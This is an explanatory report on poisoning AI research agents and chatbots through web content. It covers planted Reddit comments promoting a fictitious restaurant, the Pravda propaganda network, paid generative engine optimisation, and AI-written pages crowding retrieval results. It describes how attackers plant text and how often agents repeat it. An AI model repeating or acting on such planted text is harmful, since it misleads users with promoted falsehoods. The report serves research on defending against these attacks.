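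A deep-research agent runs many searches for one question and writes a long report with sources. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) show that reading more pages often doesn't protect an agent from a single bad one, because different searches on a subject keep returning the same few pages. They put 176 questions on 11 subjects to three open research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved belonged to sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

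An attacker could therefore find a Reddit thread that appears in many searches on a subject and add a comment to it. The researchers simulated this by altering search results before they reached the agent, and posted nothing on the live web. In one example, a sentence recommending a fictitious restaurant, Sol Azteca, appeared in the search engine's preview of a Reddit page. The agent then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" for Mexican food near Austin in its report and cited Reddit.

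Such an attack succeeds only if the search returns the altered page and the agent then uses it:

chance of a mention = chance that the page is returned × chance of a mention if it is returned

With as few as 13 words added to one page, the altered text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, their reports mentioned the promoted name 38% to 51% of the time, which works out to between 22% and 39% of all runs. When the agents received the complete Reddit thread instead of a preview, the mention rate after retrieval was still 30% to 53%, although the planted text made up at most 4% of the thread.

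The model was the same in the clean and altered runs, so the difference in the reports came entirely from retrieval. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because they would have had to post the false text publicly. They found that 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-written content, the same kind of source. Excluding all user-written content blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

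### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim that someone is deliberately feeding text to language models concerns propaganda rather than commercial spam. The Pravda network, made up of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes more than three million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, so the nonprofit suggested that their real audience might be AI systems.

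In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It used three kinds of prompt for each claim, including one that imitated someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers and debunked it in about half. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network was succeeding in a deliberate effort to influence the models.

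Alyukov and colleagues disputed this later in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a note that the information was disputed or unverified. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, Alyukov and colleagues argue that the sites appear because of data voids, not because the network has flooded the web.

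The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts invited the chatbot to repeat them. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary news questions, but it shows that they could fail on the network's subjects.

The critics have the stronger case about the cause. The 56 answers with links most likely came from a search, and spam can reach an answer that way without any effect on training. The experiment by Guerra and colleagues also shows that one page can be enough when nobody else has written about the topic.

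But flooding and data voids can work together, because a network that publishes millions of articles is more likely to have one about any obscure claim a user raises. The volume could also matter for training. Three million articles of 500 tokens each would be 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.01% of a corpus the size of FineWeb, if all were in English and survived filtering. Many are copies or translations of the same material, so the real share would be much lower. Neither study isolated what the models had learned in pretraining, so neither shows whether any of this text changed them.

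A newer test suggests that the results depend heavily on the product. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

### The trade in AI visibility

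Companies now pay for mentions in chatbots' answers much as they pay for search rankings. The industry calls this generative engine optimisation (GEO). GEO providers monitor what chatbots say about a client, write articles and post them on sites that the chatbots tend to cite. As with SEO, some of this work is harmless, such as putting accurate product details on a company's own website.

Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to test its service. The vendor published 13 posts about an invented research topic on five platforms within 28 minutes. Within an hour, one AI search service had cited one of the posts and repeated the researchers' markers, which had not appeared in any answer before the purchase. This was a single purchase on a topic without competition, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed for real products.

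The advice that GEO specialists follow also makes this kind of spam harder to recognise. Guerra and colleagues examined 15 features of web pages that earlier work had linked to citations by chatbots. Five had a significant positive effect:

- accurate technical terms
- a summary near the top
- references within the text
- statistics
- safety advice

Keyword stuffing was on the list of 15 but not among those five. A promoter who follows this advice will produce pages that look like good reference material, which many quality filters for training data also select for.

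Some consultants hope to influence training as well. Common Crawl publishes a map of the links between websites, with two scores for each domain, harmonic centrality and PageRank. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool that the consultant Metehan Yesilyurt built on this data. It covers about 18 million domains and lets users track a domain's scores from 2023 to 2025 and compare them with competitors'. Consultants use the scores to choose which sites to seek links from. Burns works for Common Crawl and also in search optimisation at the software company Intuit.

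Their theory is that a higher centrality score leads to more frequent crawling, which puts more copies in the archive and so gives more influence on the models. The link between centrality and crawling is sound, but the rest depends on whether a developer removes duplicates across crawls and whether the page passes the quality filters.

The domains with the highest scores, such as YouTube and Wikipedia, are also among those that chatbots cite most. Burns calls retrieval a confirmed reason for this, and greater presence in training data only a possible one. He also reports preliminary figures from another marketer, Brie Moreau, whose analysis covers more than two million citations. In these figures, a page ranked first on Google has a 46% to 48% chance of being cited by AI, compared with about 37% for a page ranked second and 19% to 20% for one ranked tenth.

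Retrieval would produce this pattern, since a chatbot that searches the web will tend to read the top results. Training could also contribute, because links raise a site's centrality as well as its search ranking. To separate the two effects, a marketer would have to build links to some randomly chosen brands and not to others, wait for new models, and question those models with search off. No one seems to have run such a test. Parikh's work on brand recommendations shows that models favour certain brands without searching, but not that marketing campaigns caused those preferences.

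### From chatbot answers to the next crawl

Spam pages written for chatbots to retrieve stay on the web, where crawlers can collect them to train the next generation of models. Once a model has trained on such a page, deleting the page no longer removes its influence on that model.

Some of these pages should pass the filters easily. In Moreau's data, 32.5% of AI citations went to lists that compare products or services, while less than 5% went to shop pages. This gives marketers a reason to publish more lists, which quality classifiers seem to remove less often than product pages.

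The closest measurement of the loop covers only its retrieval side. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions and collected ten web pages for each from Google. They had a small language model act as a content farm, combining these pages into new articles optimised for search. They then added up to 20 such articles per question, one at a time, and checked which pages ranked highest, using either BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by matching words, or a language model to do the ranking.

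| Ranking method | AI pages available | AI pages in top ten | AI pages among those cited | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Language model | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

If pages had been chosen at random, 67% of the top ten would have been AI-generated, so both methods favoured AI pages. Accuracy barely changed, because the generated articles contained the right answer more often than the original pages (67% versus 52%). A company that monitored only accuracy would not notice that most of its sources were now machine-written.

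Deliberately misleading pages did much worse. When they made up 67% of the pages available, they filled 19% of the top ten places under BM25 and almost none under the language model's ranking. The model that wrote the answers cited hardly any of them. The misleading pages gave altered facts on questions that honest pages also answered, so the result doesn't apply to data voids, where a false page may have no competition.

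The simulation involved no training. For training data, the best available figure is Visokay and colleagues' estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contain AI text. That estimate doesn't separate articles planted by GEO vendors from honest pages, and it describes the crawl before filtering. Nobody appears to have followed pages written for chatbots through a crawl and its filters into a new model. Researchers could do this with invented concepts like the one Liu and colleagues used, by looking for them in later crawls and finished corpora and then asking new models about them with search off.
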